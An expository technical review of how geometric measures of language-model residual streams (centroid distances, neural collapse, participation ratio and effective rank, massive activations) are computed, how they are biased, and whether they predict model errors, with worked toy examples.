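# Geometric measures of residual-stream representations and whether they predict model errors

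## The residual stream and what a geometric measurement of it is

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it produces a probability for every token that could come next. For each token, the network holds a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates by adding to its values. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the residual streams of many tokens form a cloud of points. A geometric measurement describes this cloud, such as whether it falls into clusters, how many directions it fills, or whether most of it lies to one side of the origin.

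Numbers that answer such questions are called geometric measures. Some researchers collect them to describe what happens inside a model. Others hope that the shape of the cloud will show when the model is about to make an error, which would be useful because a model's wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones. In March 2025, *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* described the relationship between geometric properties and model performance as speculative, with limited empirical grounding.

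### One token's path through the model

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of the residual stream. At any layer, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass information to later layers through the stream, which does no computation itself. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a common size for research.

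Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the steps in order. The model looks the token up in an embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry, and that row is the starting value of the vector h. Each layer then makes two additions. Attention gathers information from the vectors of this token and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then works on the one token alone:

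h ← h + Attention(h, vectors of earlier tokens)

h ← h + FeedForward(h)

The model normalises the residual vector after the last layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm divides by their root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both usually apply learned weights too. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token, so each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its column with the normalised vector. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by taking exp(z) for each token and dividing by the sum of these values over all tokens.

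As a two-dimensional example, suppose the last h is (4, 2) and the vocabulary has two tokens, with columns (1, 1) and (1, −1). The root mean square of 4 and 2 is 3.16, so RMSNorm without learned weights gives (1.26, 0.63). The logits are 1.90 and 0.63, and the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22. Starting from (8, 4) gives the same probabilities, because normalisation removes the difference in length.

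Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, explain the output by splitting the last vector into direction, which sets the relative logits, and length, which makes the distribution sharper or flatter. But their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which means that the raw length at the last layer has almost no effect on that token's probabilities. A measure that responds to raw length there is picking up something that barely affects the output. Length does matter in earlier layers, because adding the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

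Although each layer only adds to h, a shift at layer 10 does not arrive as the same shift at layer 30. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later layer responds non-linearly to the changed input. Only the last layer has a simple relation to the predictions, so a gap of a given size at a middle layer does not correspond to a fixed change in the output.

### Distances, angles and spread

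A small invented data set is enough to define the basic quantities. Group A consists of the points (4, 2), (6, 2), (5, 1) and (5, 3), and group B of (4, −2), (6, −2), (5, −1) and (5, −3).

The mean of a group of points, or its centroid, is found by averaging each coordinate. For A it is (5, 2), for B it is (5, −2), and for all eight points it is (5, 0). Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. The centroids of A and B are 4 apart by this measure.

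Cosine similarity compares directions as seen from the origin. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. For (4, 2) and (4, −2) it is 12/20, or 0.6. For (4, 2) and (8, 4) it is 1, although these points lie 4.47 apart. One identity ties the two quantities together:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ

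When distances and cosines disagree about which points are close, the vectors must vary in length. Haim and McNamee found such a disagreement in real models. In the later layers, for differing tokens in ordinary text, the angle between two representations tracked how much the model's predictions differed, while Euclidean distance showed no stable relation to that difference.

Covariance describes spread around the mean, in a table with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and a measure of how much each pair of coordinates varies together elsewhere. Over all eight points (dividing by eight), the first coordinate has variance 0.5 and the second 4.5. The two do not vary together, so the other entries are 0. The table's eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's main directions. Here those directions are the axes, so the eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5. Within group A alone, both eigenvalues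 are 0.5. The gap between the groups contributes 4 of the 4.5 for the whole cloud.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated the residual stream of a trained model, adjusted its matrices to match, and saw almost no change in its loss. Rotation preserves distances, cosines and eigenvalues, so these are sensible things to measure. But without normalisation, one could stretch the space along any direction, undo the stretch in the matrices, and have the same model with different distances. The three researchers were trying to explain an earlier finding that certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, and a few such coordinates can dominate a distance or a covariance.

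### Which points go into the cloud

A model produces one vector per token per layer, and researchers must choose which of them to group together. This choice changes the result and sometimes reverses it.

Many studies build the cloud from the last token of each of many prompts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* gives the standard reason, which is that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input. This cloud shows how a model arranges different inputs relative to each other. Using all the tokens of one prompt instead gives a cloud for that prompt, so each text can be measured separately.

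A researcher can also build a cloud from a single question by sampling several answers from the model and taking one vector from each. INSIDE does this at a middle layer and uses the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance to measure how widely they scatter, on the assumption that wider scatter means less reliable answers. The method depends on the sampled answers being able to differ. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) tested it on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The sampled answers had nearly identical hidden states, and INSIDE did no better than chance.

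*Less is More* (2025) draws tokens from a whole corpus. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares the last of 128 generated tokens with the average over all of them. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) excludes generated text because its length and correctness would add uncontrolled factors. This gives a cleaner description of the model but misses mistakes that arise while the model is writing its answer.

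*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison between clouds made from all the tokens of one prompt and clouds made from the last tokens of many prompts. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud locally. The paper reports values of around 10 for one-prompt clouds, whereas studies of many-prompt clouds typically found around 40. Shuffling the words of the text raised the dimension of the one-prompt cloud and lowered that of the many-prompt cloud. Haim and McNamee, using a different measure of dimension, also found that last tokens tend to spread over fewer directions when the text is shuffled, so the reversal does not seem to be caused by the choice of estimator.

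The explanation is less settled. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the high values in many-prompt clouds to weak overlap in meaning between prompts, but they attribute the drop after shuffling to even weaker overlap. These two explanations seem hard to reconcile.

A report that a measure peaks at some layer is incomplete unless it describes the cloud of points being measured. Even "the last token" is not a full description, because that token may be the same in every sequence or may vary. Haim and McNamee collected a thousand sequences for each condition, all ending in a full stop, and compared the full stops with the tokens in fourth place from the end, which vary. The dimensionality of the full stops' representations rose and then fell in the early layers, then levelled off. The varying tokens gave broader curves, often with several peaks. The prompt also affects the result. *From Associations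 to Activations* (2026) compared hidden states with the models' word associations, and found the best match in early-to-middle layers for prompts about a word's meaning, and in later layers when the hidden states were averaged over many natural contexts.

### What counts as an error, and how to score a prediction of it

The word "error" has several meanings in this literature. At the smallest scale, it means the loss on one token, also called surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the two-token example above, the loss is 0.25 if the likelier token follows and 1.51 if the other one does. A high loss need not be a mistake, since many texts could reasonably continue in many ways. Viswanathan and colleagues found that a prompt's average loss was close to its average entropy, which is the loss expected from the model's own probabilities.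 A measure that correlates with average loss may therefore reflect how many ways the text could reasonably continue.

An error can also be a wrong answer to a question, which requires a criterion for what counts as right. Exact match would reject "10 cents" where the reference has "$0.10". Other criteria test whether two answers mean the same thing, or use another language model to grade the answer. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models, 146 of which aim at correctness. They note that papers often leave the criterion implicit and then compare results obtained under different criteria.

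At the largest scale, error means that one model generalises worse than another. *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* reports a possible relation between lower intrinsic dimension and better generalisation. Such a relation across models does not show that dimension predicts which of a model's answers are wrong, because a better model might have a lower dimension on average while its right and wrong answers have the same dimension.

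For continuous quantities such as loss, the usual score is a rank correlation, which replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The choice of cloud matters here too. For the model OPT-6.7B, Viswanathan and colleagues report rank correlations between intrinsic dimension and loss of 0.69 and 0.73 when the cloud consists of all tokens of one prompt. Earlier work with last tokens found 0.51 and 0.13 for that model with two different estimators, and a statistically insignificant −0.46 across a mix of models and corpora. These correlations measure different things, because Viswanathan and colleagues compare prompts with each other, while the earlier work compares whole data sets.

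When answers are either right or wrong, the usual measure of an error detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. If group A holds correct answers and group B holds errors, a detector that scores each point by the negative of its second coordinate ranks every error above every correct answer, so its AUROC is 1. A detector that uses the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, because the two groups have the same first coordinates. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still be badly wrong about how likely an error is.

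Either score means little when computed on the data used to fit the detector. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a few hundred points perfectly, however they are labeled. Held-out testing guards against this by fitting the detector on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. The layer should also be chosen using only the first part, because picking the best of 32 layers is a form of fitting.

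Splitting a data set at random into training and test prompts leaves the same quirks in both parts. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect malicious prompts from their intrinsic dimension at each layer, and it classified 90 to 94% of held-out prompts correctly. In one of their three data sets, however, the malicious prompts came from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from a general text corpus, so a classifier could do well by telling the two sources apart. They also ran a harder and more informative test, training on one data set and testing on another.

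### Three claims to keep apart

The weakest claim about geometry and errors is that some measure differs, on average, between right and wrong answers. This can be true but of no practical use. Suppose a measure is normally distributed and averages a tenth of a standard deviation higher for wrong answers. With 10,000 answers of each kind, the difference is seven standard errors from zero, but the AUROC is only 0.53, where chance is 0.5.

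A stronger claim is that the measure predicts errors on new data. Testing this requires held-out cases, preferably questions of a different kind from those used in fitting. The measure can predict errors reliably even if the geometry doesn't cause them.

The most important claim in practice is that geometry predicts errors better than simpler signals do, or adds something to them. The most obvious simpler signal is the model's confidence, which anyone with access to the output probabilities already has. Length and topic are others. If long answers are more often wrong and also have a different geometry, the geometry will predict errors without adding any information beyond a word count. One way to check is partial correlation, which removes the effect of such other quantities.

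In principle, the residual stream holds at least as much information as the output probabilities, because the model computes the probabilities from it. Whether a detector can use any extra information has to be tested. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct from token probabilities and sampled answers, then added features of the hidden state. Across three models and three question sets, adding these features changed AUROC by between −0.003 and 0.036, and the change was below 0.01 in seven of the nine cases. The largest gain was on PopQA, where AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.965. Those classifiers learned from labelled examples, which many geometric measures don't use, and a single number such as the distance to a centroid is a much coarser summary of the hidden state.

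## How far apart the clusters lie

One way to describe a cloud of representations is to sort its points into groups and measure the distance between the group means. If different answers have well-separated means and little scatter, the model should presumably rarely confuse those answers. Tests of this idea depend on the choice of groups and the scale used for distance, and with few samples even identical groups look far apart.

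### Choosing the groups

Language models train by predicting the next token, so a natural choice is to group all the vectors that precede the same token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, did this for 29,233 tokens. For question answering, researchers can group vectors by the model's answer or by whether it was correct. Other studies use labels from outside the model. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, used contrasting texts for concepts such as credibility. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, used descriptions of depression that psychiatrists had sorted by symptom.

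The groups can also come from a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. K-means splits any cloud of points into separate groups, even one with no clusters, so better separation than randomly shuffled groups is weak evidence of real clusters. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) had earlier reported k-means groups hundreds of times better separated than shuffled ones. Random Gaussian clouds with the same covariance but no linguistic structure gave separations within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of those figures. This comparison is strict, because real categories help shape the covariance, but it removes most of the apparent effect.

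### Measuring the gap

In the invented groups A and B, the centroids (5, 2) and (5, −2) are 4 apart, and every point is 1 from its own centroid. A raw distance of 4 means little by itself because residual vectors grow longer with depth, which can increase raw distances even if the groups overlap as much as before.

Most measures therefore divide by the spread within groups. Henry's separation metric is

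S = ‖c_A − c_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Here c_A and c_B are the centroids, and the trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a group's covariance matrix. The trace equals the average squared distance of a group's points from their centroid, which is 1 in both groups, so S is 4. The ratio of between-group to within-group variance is the average squared distance of the centroids from their common mean, divided by the average squared distance of the points from their own centroids. It is also 4 here. A third measure, class-distance normalised variance, is the average of the two traces divided by the squared distance between the centroids, or 1/16. With two groups of equal size, any one of these measures determines the other two, because the ratio is S²/4 and the normalised variance is 1/S².

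Mahalanobis distance takes account of the direction of the spread:

d² = (c_A − c_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c_A − c_B)

where Σ is the covariance within groups. In the example, the within-group variance along the gap is 0.5, so d is 4/√0.5, or 5.66. An equivalent method, which *Representational models* describes for brain recordings, is to rescale the data until the noise is equal and uncorrelated in all directions (whitening), and then take the ordinary distance.

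| Measure | Groups A and B | All coordinates doubled | First coordinate times ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw centroid distance | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Distance over spread (S) | 4 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Between-group over within-group variance | 4 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Class-distance normalised variance | 0.06 | 0.06 | 3.16 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.66 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

The last column resembles real residual streams, which have a few very large coordinates. Stretching the first coordinate reduces S to a seventh of its value, even though the groups are as easy to tell apart as before. Henry acknowledges that two layers with the same S can differ in how well a classifier could separate the groups. Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem, but it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which does not exist when there are fewer samples than dimensions. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) compromises by keeping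 the 128 directions of greatest variance in the whole cloud and rescaling each to unit variance.

### Why estimated centroids lie too far apart

The centroid of a sample differs from the true centroid by a random error, whose expected squared length is tr Σ/n for n independent samples. When a researcher subtracts one sample centroid from another and squares the result, the errors get squared too and cannot cancel. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) derives this bias for brain recordings, and the same algebra applies here:

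expected squared distance = true squared distance + tr Σ₁/n₁ + tr Σ₂/n₂

Suppose two groups of 100 samples each come from the same distribution in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each dimension. The true centroids are 0 apart, but the expected squared distance between the sample centroids is 40.96 + 40.96, or about 82, so the groups appear about 9 apart.

Dividing by the spread makes this bias less serious. For groups of equal size and spread, the bias adds 2/n to S², whatever the number of dimensions. Henry used 250 pairs of texts per concept, so S would be about 0.09 for two identical groups. In GPT-2-XL, the separation for credibility peaked at 1.17, which is far too high to be sampling error, but values near zero in early layers are harder to interpret.

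The bias also changes with group size, which matters when comparing models. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%. Even if neither model has a true difference between its right and wrong clusters, the unit-variance example gives apparent distances of about 15 for the first model and 9 for the second. The gap arises only because the first model has 20 wrong answers to average and the second has 80.

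Splitting the samples removes the bias. The method, described in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016), computes the difference between the centroids separately in each part of the data, then takes the inner product of the two differences. The errors in the two differences are independent, so their product averages to zero. In the 100-sample example, this gives a squared distance of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, whereas the ordinary estimate gives 82. The estimate can be negative, which is harmless. According to *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026), the method cannot remove the bias from correlation distance in the same way.

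A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are as separate as the real ones. Zhu and colleagues applied such a test to 51 short descriptions of mood symptoms, bodily symptoms and suicidality. At layer 21 of Gemma-3-27B, the shuffled groups were almost never as separate as the real ones (p = 0.0002). But the test can also give a low p-value when the groups share a centroid and differ only in spread, so the researchers also tested for unequal spread and considered only layers where they found no significant difference. The test for spread gave p = 0.43 at layer 21, though with only eight suicidality texts it could easily miss a real difference.

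Neither test shows what separates the groups. In a pilot run, texts from one questionnaire were separated from all the others, regardless of the symptom they described, because that questionnaire used bullet points. Zhu and colleagues then had a language model rewrite every text as third-person prose.

### What answer centroids encode

Rana designed an experiment to rule out confusions of this kind. It used 2,256 Wikidata facts with 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. Four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered questions about these facts, and Rana recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. Each centroid is the mean over questions to which the model gave the same answer, right or wrong. Rana built the centroids from one half of the people, towns and other subjects and tested them on the other half.

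The main result is the share of test questions whose vector lies nearest the centroid of the answer the model gave. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later peaked at 94%. In the other models, it jumped similarly within one layer, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. Shuffling the answers gave a share of 6 to 8%, and using only the spelling of the question gave 11 to 18%. The ratio of between-group to within-group variance, computed without whitening, rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to highest value. Sampling error inflates low ratios the most, so it would make this rise look smaller than it is.

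The centroids depended little on the form of the question. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, centroids from plainly worded questions identified the answers to reworded ones 94% of the time, the same as the standard centroids. Centroids from one kind of fact, such as a person's citizenship, identified countries in questions about towns or films 91% of the time. Accuracy also stayed at 94% after Rana removed every direction that the unembedding matrix uses for the answer words. The centroid may still represent a plan to say the word, since such a plan does not have to lie along those directions in the middle of the network.

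Rana also took questions that the model had answered wrongly and moved their vectors by adding the right answer's centroid minus the given answer's centroid. At 90% of the way through the network, this produced the right answer in 83 to 97% of cases, compared with 2 to 4% for random moves of the same length. Before the jump, it worked in at most 1% of cases. This is good evidence that position relative to the centroids affects the answer, although moves so close to the output may simply insert the answer directly.

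A vector can lie near the centroid of the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B answered 63% of the plain questions correctly, but 94% of vectors lay nearest the centroid of the given answer, so most wrong answers must lie nearest their own centroids. Among the errors, Rana found that when the model could pick the right answer from four options, that answer's centroid tended to be among the nearest. The distance rank of the right answer's centroid separated these near misses from other errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. The right answer's rank in the output probabilities did about as well, at 0.77 to 0.82, and the model's confidence in its reply did worse, at 0.49 to 0.66. Both rankings require knowing the right answer, so neither could detect errors in practice.

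### Neural collapse

In some networks, the representations of each class converge late in training until they almost coincide at their centroid. Papyan and two colleagues described this in image classifiers in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The centroids also become equally distant from their common mean and lie in evenly spaced directions from it, so three centroids would be 120 degrees apart. The final layer's weights line up with these directions, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest centroid.

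Wu and Papyan list the usual conditions for this, and language modelling meets none of them. The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of dimensions, but their models had a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions. The classes should be equally common, but words vary in frequency. Similar inputs should belong to the same class, yet in their corpus of children's stories "Once upon a time" is followed by a comma only three quarters of the time. Training should continue after the model stops making errors, whereas language models are usually trained for only a few passes through the data.

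They trained small language models of many sizes. Larger models had less normalised within-group variance and lower loss on new text. Since size could cause both, they trained 21 copies of a single two-layer model, changing only the order of the data. Across these copies, within-group variance accounted for 19% of the differences in loss (p = 0.0485), which is weak evidence given that they tested seven measures. How evenly the centroids spread over directions and how often the model's choice matched the nearest centroid each accounted for 49%. These are all correlations across models, not across one model's predictions.

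Part of the trend with size may come from the measure used. Wu and Papyan divide the variance by the squared distance twice, while the standard version divides by it once. For the groups A and B, doubling all the coordinates leaves the standard version unchanged but cuts theirs to a quarter. Their centroids grew longer as the models got wider, so their measure would tend to fall even without any collapse. Abrahao found that this version had produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude in earlier work.

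Abrahao measured shares of variance, which have no units, in 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In all but one, 79 to 91% of the variance in the next-to-last layer was among vectors that preceded the same token. Differences between broad categories of tokens accounted for 4 to 12%, with no consistent trend as models grew. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, the centroids lay almost along one line.

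Abrahao also rejects a popular sign of collapse, an average cosine of −1/(K − 1) between K centroids. Subtracting the common mean makes the centroids sum to zero, and any K vectors of equal length that sum to zero have this average cosine. The centered centroids of A and B are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so their cosine is −1, but any other pair of groups would give the same value. Judging whether centroids are evenly spaced requires measuring how much the cosines vary.

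The reason that the groups stay wide, Abrahao argues, is that a model needs the variation to store context. Suppose a category contains two tokens. The model's preference between them depends on the vector's dot product with the difference between their unembedding columns. If the preference changes with context, the vectors must vary along that direction. Abrahao proves a minimum for D, the average squared distance from the centroid:

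D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / m²

Here q is the average probability of the first token within the pair, I is the information the context gives about the choice, and m is the maximum allowed length of the difference between the columns. If the tokens are equally likely on average and the context fully determines the choice, I is 0.69 and D must be at least 2.8/m². In 286 pairs of tokens, the variance along the relevant direction was typically 21 times its minimum. So the bound explains why the spread can't be zero, but not how large it is.

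Separation does not always grow as a model improves. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from training, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps. It fell to 5 to 7% by the middle of training and partly recovered in four of the six model sizes, while predictions improved throughout. In the small models studied in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), by contrast, within-group variation fell over training.

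### Why the same spacing can give different error rates

Spacing leaves out the direction in which each group spreads, as a change to the invented groups shows. If (4, 2) and (6, 2) in group A move to (2, 2) and (8, 2), and the matching points in group B move the same way, the centroids are still 4 apart and every point is still nearest its own. Rotating each group 90 degrees about its centroid then puts group A at (4, 2), (6, 2), (5, 5) and (5, −1). The point (5, −1) is 3 from its own centroid but only 1 from B's, and across both groups one point in four is now nearer the other group's centroid. The centroids have not moved and S is 1.79 before and after the rotation, but Mahalanobis distance falls from 5.66 to 1.89.

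*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) reports a similar test, in the opposite direction, on real networks. Its language task covers 320 common content words in children's stories, with forms such as "say" and "said" grouped together. A simple classifier takes the vector just before the word and chooses the word whose centroid, scaled to length 1, has the largest dot product with that vector. The test then rotates each group randomly and independently around its centroid. This preserves the centroids, the spread and all distances within a group, but removes any tendency for the points to vary towards other centroids.

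| Model | Accuracy before rotation | Accuracy after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 100% |
| OLMo2-13B | 56.3% | 100% |

The reported averages for Qwen3-8B help explain the size of this effect. With the length of a centroid set to 1, the right word's score exceeds its strongest rival's by about 0.49 on average. Variation within the group gives this lead a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, so the rival often scores higher. A random rotation spreads the same variation over 4,096 directions, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03.

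The amount of spread is a much weaker predictor of accuracy. Words with the same spread relative to the length of their centroid still differed in accuracy, typically by about 12 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, average relative spread rose from 1.98 to 2.20 and accuracy rose from 41% to 57%. Avidan and colleagues report that scrambling the positions of the centroids made almost no difference in a vision model, though they tried this only after the first rotation had removed the variation towards rivals.

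A formula estimates each word's accuracy from the variation along the correct centroid and the centroids of 20 rivals. For Qwen3-32B, its estimates correlate with the measured accuracies at 0.955, with one constant fitted for the whole model. The inputs come from labelled examples of the same words, so the formula accounts for known error rates but has not predicted which new cases will go wrong.

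The centroid classifier makes these errors, not the language model. A trained linear classifier was 6 percentage points more accurate on average, and the two classifiers agreed fairly well on which words were hard (correlation 0.76). Many of the errors may not be mistakes. The strongest rivals of "happy" include "glad" and "proud", and a vector that lies partly towards "glad" may be a sensible prediction, in line with Abrahao's view that the variation stores context. The rotation reaches 100% by using the identity of the next word, which the model doesn't have when it predicts.

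## How many dimensions the representations occupy

Representations in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream may occupy fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Researchers report very different figures, partly because "dimension" can mean the number of directions that carry most of the variance, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, or the number of directions that distinguish one label from another.

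The number of directions that hold most of the variance can differ from the number of coordinates needed to locate a point. Points evenly spaced around a circle vary equally in two directions, but the angle alone locates each one. Points that fill a long, thin ellipse need two coordinates, although nearly all their variance lies along one direction. In the invented groups A and B, only the second coordinate distinguishes the groups. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten raises its share of the variance to 92%, but it still doesn't help tell the groups apart.

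### Counting directions by their variance

Dividing each eigenvalue λ of the covariance matrix by the sum of them all gives that direction's share p of the variance. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = 1 / Σp²

*Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains Σp² as a collision probability, the probability of drawing the same direction twice in two random draws when each direction's chance of being drawn equals its share. With ten equal eigenvalues, Σp² is 1/10, so the participation ratio is 10. For groups A and B together, the eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5, and the ratio is 25/20.5, or 1.22.

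The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every non-zero eigenvalue, however small. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that one tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. They cite earlier work in which, for a participation ratio of k, the k largest eigenvalues typically explained 70 to 80% of the variance.

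Matrix entropy and effective rank use the same shares in a different formula:

H = −Σ p log p

effective rank = exp(H)

The shares for A and B are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325 and the effective rank is 1.38. Entropy gives small eigenvalues more weight than the participation ratio does, so effective rank is never the lower of the two. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), the two measures often agree qualitatively but can differ in size when there are many small eigenvalues.

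Papers use these names for different calculations, some of which use singular values instead of covariance eigenvalues. The data matrix for A and B, after subtracting the mean, has singular values of 6 and 2. Squaring them and dividing by the eight points gives the eigenvalues. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes effective rank from the unsquared singular values, following a 2007 definition by Roy and Vetterli. *Differential Functionalism* uses "effective rank" as another name for the participation ratio. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) uses covariance eigenvalues for a network's activations but unsquared singular values for a matrix of regression coefficients, and calls both results the participation ratio.

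| Calculation for groups A and B | Result |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio from eigenvalues | 1.22 |
| Participation ratio from singular values | 1.60 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.38 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 1.75 |
| Participation ratio from eigenvalues, mean not subtracted | 1.34 |

The last row shows the effect of centring. Without centring, the distance from the origin to the mean of the points counts as variation. The first coordinate's share rises from 10% to 85% only because all eight points lie to the right of the origin. A paper that reports an effective rank therefore has to state whether the singular values were squared and whether the mean was subtracted.

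### Too few samples and too much noise

In a space of high enough dimension, N points always lie in a flat subspace of N − 1 dimensions, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, note. A cloud of 500 vectors can therefore never show more than 499 dimensions. The participation ratio is too low well before it reaches this limit, and a short calculation gives the size of the error. For centred data, the ratio can also be written with dot products between samples:

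PR = (Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ)²

Suppose the cloud is isotropic, meaning that it spreads equally in all d dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. The squared length of a point is then about d, so the numerator is about (nd)² for n samples. In the denominator, the roughly n² pairs of different samples contribute about d each. The n pairs that match a sample with itself contribute d² each. The result is

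PR ≈ n²d² / (n²d + nd²) = dn / (d + n)

With 1,000 samples, a cloud that fills all 4,096 dimensions equally appears to have about 804.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general rule. When the researcher records every coordinate, as is usual with language models, it amounts to

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1/n + 1 / true ratio

The error is small when the true ratio is far below the number of samples, but it shrinks differences between larger values. With 483 samples, true ratios of 500 and 4,000 would be estimated at about 246 and 431, so an eightfold difference would appear less than twofold.

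The remedy is to leave out the products that use the same sample twice. In the isotropic example, this removes the nd² term from the denominator and gives d. Chun and colleagues tested a full version of this correction on the last-token vectors of 483 sentences in each of nine languages, taken from a Llama 3 model with 4,096 dimensions. The corrected estimate depended much less on the number of sentences than the uncorrected one. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was far too low at every layer, though its curve across layers kept its overall shape and lost only the finer detail.

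Noise has the opposite effect, because it adds a little variance in every direction. For example, a cloud with a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0 in the other 4,086 has a participation ratio of 10. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 in each direction raises the ratio to about 245 and the effective rank to about 2,040. The effective rank rises more because entropy is more sensitive to small eigenvalues.

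*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both errors in a table of token representations, each averaged over several contexts. The averages still contain some noise, and the variance behind that noise differed by a factor of 700 across training runs, so comparing runs does not cancel it. Taking the covariance between two halves of the contexts removes the bias, just as splitting the data does for distances between centroids.

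### Massive activations

A single unusual token can also sharply lower the measured dimension. If the eight points of A and B are given a third coordinate, equal to 100 for the point (4, 2) and 0 for the other seven, the participation ratio falls from 1.22 to 1.01, because nearly all the variance now lies between that point and the rest. Subtracting the mean doesn't correct this, but leaving out the point raises the ratio to 1.17.

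Trained transformers contain such points. A massive activation is a coordinate whose value at a few tokens is at least thousands of times larger than typical values. It usually occurs at the first token in the sequence, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), massive activations can appear as early as the first layer, stay roughly constant through most of the network, and shrink in the last few layers. They act as fixed biases, largely independent of the text. They also accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of the attention despite having little meaning.

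Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, used massive activations to explain why the matrix entropy of a sequence's representations drops sharply in the middle layers. They proved a lower bound on the largest singular value σ₁ of the matrix whose rows are the sequence's residual vectors:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Here M is the squared length of the first token's vector, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first. The bound holds because σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections onto any single direction, and the first token's direction gives M + αR. The leading direction's share of the total is therefore at least (M + αR)/(M + R). In a sequence of 1,000 tokens where the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is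 at least 90.9%, even if none of the others align with it.

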